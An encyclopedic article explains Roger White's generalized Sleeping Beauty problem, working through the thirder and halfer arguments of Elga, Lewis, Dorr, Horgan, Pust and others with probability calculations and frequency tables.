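# Roger White's Generalized Sleeping Beauty Problem

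## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the case for one third, 2000 to 2005

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and belief. Experimenters put a person, Beauty, to sleep and wake her either once or twice, depending on the toss of a fair coin. Each time she wakes, she remembers no earlier waking and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed Heads. Most philosophers who have written about the puzzle answer 1/3, and a minority answer 1/2. White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, changed the story so that each waking happens only with some chance, and argued that the main arguments for 1/3 then lead to a result that cannot be right. He applied those arguments to the changed case almost step for step, so the details of the originals matter.

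### The original story

In White's telling, Beauty hears the whole plan on Sunday. She will sleep through the next two days except for one or two brief wakings, depending on a coin toss. If the coin lands Heads, the experimenters will wake her only on Monday. If it lands Tails, they will wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Nobody will tell her what day it is, and a Tuesday waking would feel just like a Monday one. The question is what she should think about the coin when she wakes on Monday.

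The philosophical debate began with Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Elga remarks that the forgetting drug does not have to exist, so long as Beauty believes the set-up is as described.

A credence is a degree of belief, measured as a probability from 0 to 1. Both camps agree that on Sunday Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2, since she knows that the coin is fair and knows nothing else that bears on how it will land.

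Conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences on evidence, sets the new credences equal to the old ones conditional on everything newly learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. The credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes drops to zero, and the remaining credences are multiplied by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Suppose a fair die has landed out of sight, so that each face has credence 1/6, and a friend who can see it reports an even number. The credence in each odd face drops to zero, and the credence in each even face rises to 1/3. The credences in the remaining possibilities keep their ratios to one another because the evidence does not distinguish between those possibilities.

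Self-locating information is information about who, when or where one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells an example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and an account of the library detailed enough for him to draw a map of it, but he still doesn't know who he is or which aisle he is in.

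Beauty is in a similar position with respect to time, and conditionalization was not designed for that. On Sunday she is certain that it is Sunday. When she wakes, she is certain that it isn't, but she can't tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Under conditionalization, a claim that becomes certain stays certain, so the rule can't model this change. Nor can it model a more ordinary case, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a professor is sure at 11:30 that it is not yet noon and later has to give up that belief. The rule needs a supplement, and halfers (who answer 1/2) and thirders (who answer 1/3) disagree about what follows for the probability of heads.

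### The halfer's reason, and a rival count

Halfers argue that Beauty's credence in Heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes. It was 1/2 on Sunday, and a credence shouldn't change without relevant news. She knew all along that the experimenters would wake her at least once, whichever way the coin fell, so finding herself awake is no surprise. She may learn something she would put as "I am awake now", but, as White says on the halfer's behalf, it is hard to see how that could bear on the coin.

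The opposing case for 1/3 is equally short and counts wakings. Winkler, surveying the debate in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, imagines repeating the experiment 100 times. Beauty will wake about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings will follow Heads. Halfers reply that one should count tosses, half of which land Heads. Both counts are correct, but they don't settle the original question of which frequency Beauty's credence in a single run should match.

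### Elga's two lemmas

Elga's own argument needs no repetition and no betting. On waking, Beauty knows that she is in exactly one of three predicaments:

- Heads-Monday: the coin lands Heads and it is Monday.
- Tails-Monday: the coin lands Tails and it is Monday.
- Tails-Tuesday: the coin lands Tails and it is Tuesday.

The last two predicaments differ only in where Beauty is within the same world. Since the coin lands Heads if and only if she is in Heads-Monday, her credence in that predicament equals her credence in Heads. The argument derives this credence from two lemmas, each about what she should believe if she learned a little more.

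Elga's first lemma is that, given Tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would know that she was in either Tails-Monday or Tails-Tuesday. The two are subjectively alike, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she has no reason to favour one and should divide her credence equally. This argument relies on a principle of indifference, and such principles have long been controversial, but Elga's version is very restricted. It applies only to indistinguishable moments within the same possible world, so it does not require equal credence in different possible worlds.

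**Lemma 2: given Monday, Heads and Tails are equally likely.** The experimenters wake Beauty on Monday whatever the coin does, so they don't need the result until Monday night. They could toss the coin before or after waking her, and the order should make no difference to her credence. Suppose she knows that they will toss it on Monday night. If she then learned that it was Monday, her credence in Heads would be her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land Heads, which is 1/2. The experimenters' plans for Tuesday seem irrelevant to this credence.

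Elga then takes what she should believe after learning each of these things to equal her present credence conditional on it, as conditionalization requires. Writing P for her credences on waking:

P(Tails-Monday | Tails) = 1/2, so P(Tails-Monday) = P(Tails-Tuesday).

P(Heads-Monday | Monday) = 1/2, so P(Heads-Monday) = P(Tails-Monday).

All three credences are therefore equal. The predicaments are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so the credences sum to 1. Each is therefore 1/3, and P(Heads) = 1/3.

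The algebra is correct, so anyone who wants to keep 1/2 must reject either one of the lemmas or the assumption that Beauty's credence after learning something should equal her earlier credence conditional on it.

### Lewis's reply

David Lewis rejected the second lemma. His 2001 reply to Elga was the only explicit defence of 1/2 in print that White knew of five years later. Lewis relied on the halfer's principle that only new relevant evidence should change a credence, and he judged that waking supplies none, so the credence in Heads stays at 1/2. He accepted the first lemma, which splits the other half evenly, giving Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday 1/4 each.

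Now let someone tell Beauty that it is Monday. She drops Tails-Tuesday and rescales:

P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Lewis accepted this consequence. The two accounts run as follows.

| Beauty's credence in Heads | Thirder | Halfer, following Lewis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On Sunday | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On waking | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| On learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In both columns, learning that it is Monday raises Beauty's credence in Heads by 1/6. On the thirder's view, it rises from 1/3 to the coin's known chance of 1/2, while on Lewis's view it starts at that chance and rises to 2/3.

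If the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night, Lewis's view implies that Beauty, once told it is Monday, is 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land Heads. Winkler calls this a hard position to maintain. Lewis defended it by arguing that the announcement gives Beauty evidence about the future, namely that she is not yet in it, and that such evidence can justify a credence that differs from a known chance.

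Winkler offers a variant that makes the defence look weaker. Half of the people who take a new sleeping pill sleep through the night. The other half wake once, go back to sleep and forget about it. Bob takes the pill, wakes, and sees that it is morning. Everyone wakes in the morning whether or not the pill worked, so his credence that it worked ought to be 1/2, but by Lewis's reasoning it should be 2/3. Any extra waking is in the past, so Bob cannot appeal to information about the future, and 2/3 seems no more plausible than it did for the coin.

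### The Arntzenius-Dorr argument

Cian Dorr in 2002 and Frank Arntzenius in 2003 independently reached 1/3 by another argument, which doesn't depend on what Beauty would think if she learned the day. They changed the story so that she is also conscious, at least for a moment, in a fourth predicament, Heads-Tuesday.

In Dorr's version, quoted in Bradley's *Sleeping Beauty* (2003), the experimenters wake Beauty on both days regardless of the coin. After Tails, she gets the original drug, which destroys her memories of Monday. After Heads, she gets a weaker drug that only delays them. When she wakes on Tuesday after Heads, the first minute is like that of any other waking. Then her memories of Monday return, and she realises what day it is and how the coin fell. Arntzenius replaced this Tuesday waking with a vivid dream, which Beauty can tell from waking life by pinching herself, since pinching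 doesn't hurt in the dream.

During the first minute, Beauty cannot tell which of the four predicaments she is in, so each gets credence 1/4. When the minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out Heads-Tuesday. This evidence doesn't favor any of the other three, so their credences stay equal and rise to 1/3 each. Heads is true in only one of them, Heads-Monday, so her credence in Heads is 1/3.

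To apply the answer from the altered story to the original problem, the argument needs a further premise, that after the minute is up Beauty has the same total information as in the original problem. In both cases she knows that she is in one of the same three predicaments, and she knows nothing else relevant. Dorr supported the premise with a series of cases, each so slightly different from the next that it would be odd for the answer to change between them.

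Bradley accepts the argument for 1/3 in the altered story but rejects its transfer to the original problem. In Dorr's version, Beauty might have had the flood of memories, which would have raised her credence in Heads to 1, so its absence counts against Heads. She had a 1/4 chance of rising to 1 and a 3/4 chance of falling to 1/3, which average to 1/2, her credence during the first minute. In the original problem, no experience she could have would reveal that the coin had landed Heads, so on Bradley's view she has no missing experience to update on.

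The difference is real, but whether it matters depends on whether Beauty's credence should depend only on what she now knows about her predicament or also on what she might have found out instead. A thirder can add that Heads-Tuesday was also a possibility in the original story, though Beauty would have been asleep, and that she rules it out by being awake. But this implies that she learns something by waking, and thirders disagree about whether she does.

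### Whether Beauty learns anything

Elga holds that she does not. New information, as he defines it, is evidence that rules out some possible world not ruled out before. In every world that Beauty took seriously on Sunday, the experimenters wake her on Monday, so waking rules out none of them. Her credence changes because her position in time has become relevant to Heads. If on Sunday she had been unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, her credence in Heads would have been 1/2 on either supposition. On waking, it is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is:

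(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3.

Elga acknowledges that his answer of 1/3 conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. The principle implies that someone who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow, and expects neither new information nor any mental mishap in between, should have that credence today. On Sunday Beauty is certain that she will wake on Monday with credence 1/3 in Heads, yet her credence on Sunday should plainly be 1/2. Halfers can use this conflict as an argument against 1/3, but Elga treats it as a counterexample to the principle.

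Winkler shows that such failures don't depend on exotic drugs. Fred lives in a town where a siren sounds at exactly 7:00 if snow has closed the school. He wakes well before then, without a clock, and thinks a closure is as likely as not. As time passes without a siren, he becomes less confident of a closure, because 7:00 may already have passed. He knows when he wakes that he will be less confident at 6:59, but this gives him no reason to be less confident already. He won't know that it is 6:59 when it comes, just as Beauty won't know that it is Monday. The example considerably weakens the Reflection objection, though it does not by itself show that Beauty's credence should change on waking.

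Other thirders say that Beauty does gain relevant information. Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, identifies it as the self-locating information that the experimenters have woken her today. Horgan counts Ruth Weintraub as an ally, and finds Dorr and Arntzenius close in spirit but not explicit on the matter. Winkler places both of them firmly on this side, and puts Christopher Hitchcock and Bradley Monton with Elga on the other. All of these thirders still answer 1/3 in the original problem.

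## White's argument of 2006

White's version differs from the original story only in that a random device wakes Beauty. Each time the experimenters activate it, it has the same chance c of waking her, where c is above 0 and at most 1. They activate it on the days when they would have woken her in the original story, which means only on Monday if the coin lands Heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands Tails. As before, she remembers no earlier waking. She knows the whole plan on Sunday, including the value of c.

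When c = 1, the device never fails and the problem is the same as the original. When c is lower, Beauty may sleep through both days. The device has one chance to wake her after Heads and two after Tails, so being awake is some evidence for Tails. White expects even committed halfers to accept this, so they too must give up the answer 1/2 when c is below 1. Halfers and thirders still disagree about how far Beauty's credence in Heads should fall and whether the size of the fall should depend on c.

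### Why the thirder's answer stays at 1/3

Elga's first lemma was that, given Tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. Suppose Beauty wakes and learns that the coin landed Tails. She knows that the experimenters activate the device on both days after Tails, and that it has the same chance of waking her each time. She has no more reason to think it is Monday than Tuesday, so she should divide her credence equally between the two days.

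The lemma needs slightly more support here than it did at c = 1. Elga applied his indifference principle only within a single possible world. With c below 1, the device may work on only one of the two days, in which case a Monday waking and a Tuesday waking belong to different worlds. Those two worlds are equally probable, since each has a chance of c(1 − c) given Tails. If the device works on both days, the principle applies as before. The two days are therefore still equally probable.

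The second lemma was that Heads and Tails are equally likely, given that it is Monday. If the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty's credence in Heads on learning that it is Monday should still be 1/2. The device does not change this, because its chance of waking her on Monday is c whether the coin lands Heads or Tails.

From the two lemmas the algebra runs as it did before, and each of the three predicaments gets 1/3.

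White extends the Arntzenius-Dorr argument in the same way. In the altered story, the experimenters also activate the device on Tuesday after Heads, and if it wakes Beauty then, she soon discovers that it is Heads-Tuesday. The device has the same chance of waking her in each of the four predicaments, so each still gets credence 1/4 at first. Once she rules out Heads-Tuesday, each of the other three still rises to 1/3.

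A calculation by Horgan shows what happens to c along the way. Beauty first sets aside the fact that the experimenters have woken her today, and gives each of the four combinations of coin and day a credence of 1/4. The probability that it is Heads-Monday and she wakes today is then c/4. It is also c/4 for Tails-Monday and for Tails-Tuesday, while for Heads-Tuesday it is 0. The total probability that she wakes today is 3c/4, so

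P(Heads-Monday | Beauty wakes today) = (c/4) / (3c/4) = 1/3.

The c cancels because a lower setting makes every possible waking less likely by the same factor.

White claims only that thirders have no less reason to accept the lemmas when c is below 1 than when it equals 1, not that the lemmas are true. He concludes that anyone who trusts the original arguments should answer 1/3 whatever the value of c.

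### What Beauty learns when c is below 1

White thinks this constancy cannot be right. When c is below 1 and Beauty wakes, she learns the following proposition, of which she could not be certain on Sunday:

W: Beauty is awake at least once during the experiment.

Given Heads, the device has to work on its only try, so the probability of W is c. Given Tails, W is false only if the device fails twice, which has probability (1 − c)². Therefore

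P(W | Heads) = c

P(W | Tails) = 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c².

Walleghem (2024), in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*, gets the second figure by adding the chance of exactly one waking, 2c(1 − c), to the chance of two wakings, c².

How strongly W supports Tails depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 2 − c. At c = 1 the ratio is 1, and W supports neither Heads nor Tails because it was certain all along. The ratio is 1.5 at c = 0.5 and 1.9 at c = 0.1. It approaches 2 as c approaches 0, because a second try adds proportionally more when a single try is likely to fail.

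White describes this as a growing "difference" between the two likelihoods as c decreases. If he means the arithmetic difference, c − c², he is mistaken, because it is largest at c = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 on either side. Horgan restates the point using the ratio, which does grow steadily as c falls. The slip does not affect the argument, because conditionalization depends on the ratio.

White concludes that Beauty's credence in Heads when she wakes should vary to some degree with c, whatever else is true of it. The thirder's arguments imply that it doesn't vary at all.

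White's inference assumes that nothing else Beauty learns on waking offsets the changing strength of W, and Horgan and other thirders dispute this assumption. But Elga's explanation of the shift in the original problem, where Beauty gains no new information, does not supply such an offset. When c is below 1, waking rules out the possible worlds in which the device never works, and these are more likely on Heads than on Tails. By Elga's own definition, then, Beauty has new information in favour of Tails that she lacked in the original problem, yet his lemmas lead to the same 1/3.

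### The halfer's result

In the generalized problem, White has halfers treat W as the strongest new information Beauty gets and conditionalize on it in the ordinary way. Her Sunday credence in Heads is 1/2, so

P(Heads | W) = (1/2 × c) / [(1/2 × c) + 1/2 × (2c − c²)]

= c / (3c − c²)

= 1 / (3 − c).

| Waking chance c | Probability of W on Heads | Probability of W on Tails | Credence in Heads, White's halfer | Credence in Heads, thirder |
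| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.345 | 1/3 |

As c, the chance of waking on any one occasion, approaches 1, the halfer's credence approaches 1/2, the halfer's answer to the original problem. As c approaches 0, it approaches 1/3. White regards this as a good result for halfers, since it makes 1/3 correct only in that limit.

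Walleghem (2026) writes in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* that, in White's view, the generalized problem seems to support 1/2. That is a fair description of the result at c = 1, but for any lower c, White's halfer has a credence in Heads below 1/2.

### Counting 1,600 runs

Counting the results of repeated runs, which White does not do, shows where the two answers come from. If the experimenters run the experiment 1,600 times with c = 0.5, and each outcome occurs in exact proportion to its probability, the coin lands Heads in 800 runs and Tails in 800.

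| What happens in the run | Runs | Wakings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, and the device wakes Beauty on Monday | 400 | 400 |
| Heads, and she sleeps through | 400 | 0 |
| Tails, and the device wakes her on both days | 200 | 400 |
| Tails, and it wakes her on Monday only | 200 | 200 |
| Tails, and it wakes her on Tuesday only | 200 | 200 |
| Tails, and she sleeps through | 200 | 0 |

Beauty wakes at least once in 1,000 of the runs, and 400 of these are Heads runs, which gives the halfer's answer of 0.4. There are 1,200 wakings in all, and 400 of them follow Heads, which gives the thirder's answer of 1/3. The two counts differ only because each of the 200 runs where the device works on both days is one run with two wakings.

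As c gets smaller, the halfer's answer moves towards 1/3 because runs with two wakings become rare. At c = 0.1, only 8 of the 1,600 runs contain two wakings. Beauty wakes at least once in 232 runs and has 240 wakings altogether. Heads accounts for 80 of each, so the proportion of Heads is 0.345 among runs with a waking and 1/3 among wakings.

The wakings at c = 0.5 also divide evenly among Elga's three predicaments, with 400 each in Heads-Monday, Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday. Changing c changes these numbers but keeps them equal. Both lemmas therefore hold at every setting as statements about how often each kind of waking occurs, and a credence that matches the frequency among wakings would be the thirder's constant 1/3. But the count cannot establish that Beauty's credence ought to match that frequency, a claim already disputed in the original problem.

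### The 25-day case

White offers a more extreme case to make the constancy look worse. The experimenters still activate the device only on Monday after Heads, but they activate it once a day for 25 days after Tails. The waking chance is 0.1.

Given Heads, W has probability 0.1. Given Tails, it is false only if the device fails 25 times in a row, so its probability is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. White argues that such a large gap should surely make a difference to Beauty's credence when she wakes. Conditionalizing on W gives

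P(Heads | W) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.93) ≈ 0.097.

If the device were set to c = 1, W would be certain on either outcome and the halfer's credence would stay at 0.5. Changing the setting therefore lowers the credence from 0.5 to just under 0.1.

For the thirder, there are now 26 predicaments: Heads-Monday and one for each of the 25 days after Tails. By the first lemma, the 25 Tails days are equally likely, and by the second, the first of them is as likely as Heads-Monday. Each predicament therefore gets 1/26, so Beauty's credence in Heads is about 0.038. The same reasoning applies whether c is 0.1 or 1. White objects that the thirder's answer is the same in both cases, even though W is more than nine times as likely on Tails as on Heads when c is 0.1 and is useless as evidence when c is 1.

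At both settings, though, the thirder is more confident of Tails than White's halfer is. The same is true in the two-day problem, where the halfer's credence in Heads, 1/(3 − c), is above the thirder's 1/3 for every permitted value of c. The thirder's answer depends on the expected number of wakings, and the halfer's on the chance of at least one. On Heads there is only one try, so the two quantities are equal. On Tails the chance of at least one waking never exceeds the expected number and is usually much lower. In the 25-day case with c = 0.1, the expected number of wakings is 0.1 on Heads and 2.5 on Tails, a ratio of 25, while the ratio for the chance of at least one waking is only about 9.3.

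White can therefore object only that the thirder's credence in Tails stays constant while the support from W changes, not that the credence is too low to reflect that support. This weakens the example somewhat. A thirder who accepts 1/26 at c = 1 already favours Tails more than W alone would require at c = 0.1, and may see no reason to favour it even more at that setting. But the thirder still has to explain why the total support for Tails stays the same when W supports Tails more strongly at lower settings.

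### The unidentified error, and the halfer's cost

White admits that he has not found the exact error in the arguments of Elga, Arntzenius and Dorr, but he thinks his challenge should still undermine their case for 1/3. This reasoning is legitimate as far as it goes, since an argument with a false conclusion must contain an error, even if nobody can identify it. However, a halfer who adopts 1/(3 − c) has to reject at least one of Elga's lemmas or how they are used, and White does not work out the drawbacks of doing so.

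Suppose the halfer keeps the first lemma. On waking, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/(3 − c), which leaves (2 − c)/(3 − c) for Tails. The lemma divides this equally between the two days, so Tails-Monday gets (2 − c)/(2(3 − c)). Now someone tells her that it is Monday, and she conditionalizes on that. She drops Tails-Tuesday and rescales:

P(Heads | Monday) = [1/(3 − c)] / [1/(3 − c) + (2 − c)/(2(3 − c))]

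= 2 / (4 − c).

At c = 1 this is 2/3, the figure that Lewis accepted in the original problem. It is about 0.571 at c = 0.5 and about 0.513 at c = 0.1. It gets closer to 1/2 as c falls but stays above it, because c is always above 0. So for every c, once Beauty knows that it is Monday, she is more than 1/2 confident that a fair coin will land Heads, even if the experimenters have yet to toss it. In the 1,600 runs, half of the 800 Monday wakings are Heads-wakings.

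Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, calls the corresponding result in the original problem "a bitter pill to swallow". Other halfers, called double halfers, avoid this result by refusing to conditionalize in this way on what day it is.

White's device helps them somewhat when c is below 1. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she also learns that the device worked on Monday, which she did not know on Sunday. The device had chance c of working that day whether the coin landed Heads or Tails, so if she returns to her Sunday credences and conditionalizes directly on this fact, her credence in Heads is 1/2. If she starts instead from her credences on waking, as Lewis's followers recommend, it is 2/(4 − c). A halfer who accepts White's formula for Beauty's credence on waking must still choose between these two ways of updating when she learns the day.

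## Replies by thirders, 2006 to 2026

White left thirders to explain why their answer stays at 1/3 even though W supports Tails more strongly as the waking chance falls. Cian Dorr, whose argument White had extended, replied while White's paper was forthcoming. He began with a case in which White's reasoning creates a problem for halfers.

### Dorr's weather

Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, keeps the original story, in which Beauty is certain to wake, and adds a skylight through which she sees the weather as soon as she wakes. The weather can be in any of n states, which she considers equally likely on any day. She takes Monday's weather to be independent of Tuesday's and of the coin. Only the weather can differ between her wakings.

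Suppose she wakes and sees drizzle. If n is above 1, she learns a proposition of which she was not certain on Sunday:

D: Beauty wakes at least once during the experiment while it is drizzling.

After Heads she has one chance of waking to drizzle, so D has probability 1/n. After Tails she has two chances, and D has probability 1 − ((n − 1)/n)². If she conditionalizes on D as White's halfer conditionalizes on W, the prior credences of 1/2 cancel and

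P(Heads | D) = (1/n) / [1/n + 1 − ((n − 1)/n)²] = n / (3n − 1).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by n gives 1/(3 − 1/n), which is White's formula with c = 1/n. The two formulas agree because each waking has a 1/n chance of being drizzly, just as each activation of White's device has a chance c of producing a waking. The answer is 1/2 with one kind of weather, 0.4 with two, about 0.345 with ten, and about 0.334 with a hundred.

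Drizzle has no special connection with Tails. Whatever Beauty sees lowers her credence in Heads by the same amount. Suppose there are 800 runs, and each waking is either sunny or cloudy. She wakes to sun at least once in 200 of the 400 Heads runs and in 300 of the 400 Tails runs, so Heads makes up 40% of the runs with a sunny waking. The figure for cloud is the same. Both figures can be below 50% because 200 of the Tails runs contain one waking of each kind and so count in both groups.

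Real wakings differ in many details besides the weather. Dorr mentions the shadows on the ceiling, the noise of traffic, and whether Beauty is hungry or thirsty. A halfer who reasons in White's way should set Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 only in the far-fetched case where she knows in advance that the two wakings would feel exactly alike, and otherwise very near 1/3. Dorr finds it obvious that extraneous details can't matter like this.

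Some halfers accept the result. In reply, Dorr describes a Beauty who wakes in the same state of sensory deprivation on both occasions and knows that she will shortly open her eyes and see the weather. On these halfers' view, her credence in Heads is 1/2 with her eyes closed and close to 1/3 once she has looked, whatever she sees. Dorr calls it absurdly irrational for her to stay at 1/2 before she looks, when she already knows that her credence will then be close to 1/3.

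Thirders also expect a shift, since on Sunday Beauty can foresee that she will wake with a credence of 1/3. But she loses track of time between Sunday and her waking, which she does not do between closing her eyes and opening them. If the weather can only be sunny or cloudy, she knows that exactly one of "it is sunny now" and "it is cloudy now" is true. If she conditionalizes on whichever she finds, her possible later credences must average to her present one, so they cannot both be 0.4 when her present credence is 0.5. The halfer gets 0.4 in both cases only by replacing "it is sunny now" with the weaker claim that it is sunny during at least one waking. A halfer could instead ignore the weather and stay at 1/2, but would then need a reason to conditionalize on W and not on D.

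Dorr's own explanation is that evidence includes self-locating evidence as well as propositions about what the world is like, and that one kind can favour a claim more strongly while the other favours it less. Similarly, someone's visual evidence for a claim may grow while her auditory evidence for it shrinks, leaving her no more confident. As n rises or c falls, the propositions Beauty learns favour Tails more strongly, but her self-locating evidence favours it less. Dorr only outlines this explanation and does not calculate the size of the second effect.

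### Horgan on being awakened today

Horgan bases his calculation on what he says Beauty learns, "I am awakened today by the experimenters". This is logically stronger than W. If the coin landed Heads and the device woke her on Monday, W is still true on Tuesday, even though she is asleep all day.

This is the calculation in which c cancelled, leaving 1/3 at every setting. Horgan calls the method synchronic Bayesian updating because Beauty does all of it at one time, after waking. She assigns the four preliminary probabilities of 1/4 using only part of what she knows, leaving out that she is awake but keeping that today is Monday or Tuesday. Heads-Tuesday is among the four because what she knew on Sunday allows for such a day.

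Horgan accepts White's premise that W favours Tails more strongly when c is lower. He thinks the mistake is to conditionalize on W when Beauty has stronger information. If she started from the same four preliminary probabilities and learned only W, her credence in Heads would be White's 1/(3 − c). But half of that credence would be in Heads-Tuesday, which she can rule out because she is awake.

Horgan's probabilities also give the size of the offset that Dorr describes. Suppose Beauty first learns W and then learns that she wakes today. Given Heads and W, the device wakes her only on Monday, so the probability that it wakes her today is the probability that today is Monday, which is 1/2. Given Tails and W, the probability that it wakes her today is c/(2c − c²), or 1/(2 − c). Learning W therefore favours Tails by a factor of 2 − c, and then learning that she wakes today favours Tails by a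 factor of 2/(2 − c).

| Waking chance c | Factor in favour of Tails from W | Further factor from "today" | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 2 |

When c = 1, Beauty wakes on both days after Tails and on only one after Heads, so learning that today is a waking day is strong evidence for Tails. When c = 0.1, a Tails run with any waking nearly always has just one, like a Heads run, so the same news barely favours Tails. In White's 25-day case with c = 0.1, W favours Tails by a factor of about 9.3, and learning that today is a waking day favours it by a further factor of about 2.7. With c = 1, the factors are 1 and 25. The product is 25 in both cases, so the thirder's answer doesn't change. This meets White's challenge, provided that Beauty is entitled to the four preliminary probabilities.

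Horgan thinks that White's problem is a difficulty for thirders such as Elga, who hold that Beauty learns nothing relevant in the original story. On that view, W looks like the strongest relevant news she gets when c is below 1, and it is very hard to see how changes in its strength could leave her credence unaffected. Horgan therefore counts White's problem as a point in favour of his own version of thirdism, at least until thirders like Elga can say where White goes wrong.

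Part of this disagreement may be verbal. Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, notes that Elga uses "information" in a restricted sense that excludes self-locating truths. Elga could count "I am awakened today" as evidence but not as information in this sense, and so could give Dorr's reply. He would then have to agree with Horgan that this evidence bears on how the coin landed.

### Can Beauty doubt that she is awake?

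The calculation requires Beauty, while awake, to give "I am awakened today" a probability below 1. In *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, Pust (2008) argues that this misunderstands epistemic probability, which he defines as the degree to which someone in a possible epistemic situation ought to believe a statement. On this view, anyone in such a situation ought to be certain of "I am conscious now". Beauty also knows that if she is conscious now, the experimenters have woken her today. "I am awakened today" therefore has probability 1 from the start, and Heads-Tuesday has probability 0. In White's problem, c would then never enter the calculation, and the four possibilities would not have the equal probabilities of 1/4 that produce the answer 1/3.

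Horgan replied that it doesn't matter whether anyone could be in Heads-Tuesday and wonder about it. His preliminary probabilities measure how strongly a particular part of Beauty's information supports each possibility, and that part supports Heads-Tuesday to degree 1/4. The reply has some merit, since a patient who wakes after a dangerous operation is certain that she survived but can still ask how likely her survival was and treat it as evidence that the surgeon was good. The comparison is imperfect because the patient could have had an ordinary credence before the operation that she would survive, whereas Beauty had no credence on Sunday about "today", meaning the day on which she now finds herself.

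Pust objected that degrees of support must constrain rational credence in some way if they are to settle what Beauty should believe. Pust argued that the most plausible account of support that meets this condition conflicts with Horgan's argument on each of the three main theories of what people think when they think "I" or "now". Horgan thus needs a notion of support that gives Heads-Tuesday 1/4 and still settles what Beauty should believe.

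Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, offered a new argument for 1/3 that they say is immune to two of Pust's attacks. It relies on a principle they call generalized conditionalization, specifically a form they call "synchronic conditionalization on old information". Pust raised several objections. Horgan (2015), in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*, replied that these objections required further elaboration of the argument but did not undermine it.

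Horgan says the principle departs from ordinary conditionalization in two ways. It lets the thinker use possibilities about her present position in time that were not among her earlier ones, such as "today is Tuesday and the coin landed Heads". It also lets her set aside something she already knows, assign probabilities without it, and then conditionalize on it. A halfer can still resist the argument by rejecting either step, so the exchange moved the dispute from Beauty's case to the rules for updating.

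Russell's reasoning avoids Pust's first objection by leaving Beauty certain throughout that she woke today. He imagines someone who wakes up disoriented, notices that she has woken, and finds three trustworthy cards. From the first two she learns that it is Monday or Tuesday and that someone has flipped a fair coin. Each combination of coin and day now has probability 1/4. From the third she learns that she does not wake on Tuesday if the coin landed Heads. She eliminates Heads-Tuesday, and the probabilities of the other three combinations rise to 1/3 each. Beauty has the same evidence, although she learned the rule about Tuesday before she went to sleep. White's device would not change the result, since it has the same chance of waking her in each of the three remaining combinations.

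Russell does not think this settles the matter, because Beauty has other evidence. He also reports a suggestion by Bernhard Salow that Beauty may learn from the third card not only that she is not awake on a Heads-Tuesday, but also that the experimenters' plan ensures this. With suitable starting probabilities, that stronger information supports 1/2. Russell judges such starting probabilities to be poorly motivated, but halfers could use them to defend their answer.

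Schwarz objects that Horgan leaves out a piece of evidence, Beauty's memory of what she believed on Sunday. A rational person should normally trust her earlier self. If she used to think that A would be true if E were the next thing she learned, and she now learns E, knowing that she has learned nothing in between, she should believe A. Applied to credences, this principle would favour White's halfer if Beauty could be sure that W was the next thing she learned after Sunday, since her Sunday credence in Heads given W was 1/(3 − c). But she can't be sure, because if it is Tuesday, she may have learned W on Monday and forgotten.

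### A lucid dream

Horgan's preliminary probabilities would be much less controversial if Beauty had held them earlier. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty: Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder*, constructs a case in which she does. Lucid Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, however the coin lands. She knows that she is dreaming, remembers the plan, and reasons well. Each afternoon, the experimenters wake her if and only if it is Monday or the coin landed Tails.

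During the dream she has no reason to favour either day or either result of the toss, and no reason to connect the two, so each of the four combinations has credence 1/4. Knowing the plan does not yet change these credences. Ackermans compares it to hearing a person announce that he will raise his hand in a minute if and only if it is Monday or a coin landed Tails. Until the minute is up, the listener learns nothing about the day or the coin.

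That afternoon the experimenters wake Beauty. In the dream, her credence that they would wake her was 3/4, and her credence that they would wake her and the coin had landed Heads was 1/4. Conditionalizing on being awakened gives her a credence of 1/3 in Heads. Pust's argument that "I am awakened today" must have probability 1 doesn't apply, because she was conscious in the dream without knowing whether anyone would wake her that day.

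Pust also objects to any conditionalizing on self-locating evidence. If "today is Monday" thought at 12:05 is a different proposition from "today is Monday" thought at 12:00, then nobody could have had an earlier credence in what she learns at 12:05. Ackermans replies that "today" can refer to the whole day, which makes the two thoughts the same. Even if they are different, someone who knows at one o'clock that it is Monday ought to know it a minute later, and any principle that guarantees this will also let Lucid Beauty carry her credences from the morning to the afternoon. She knows that no day has passed, because she has a dream every morning.

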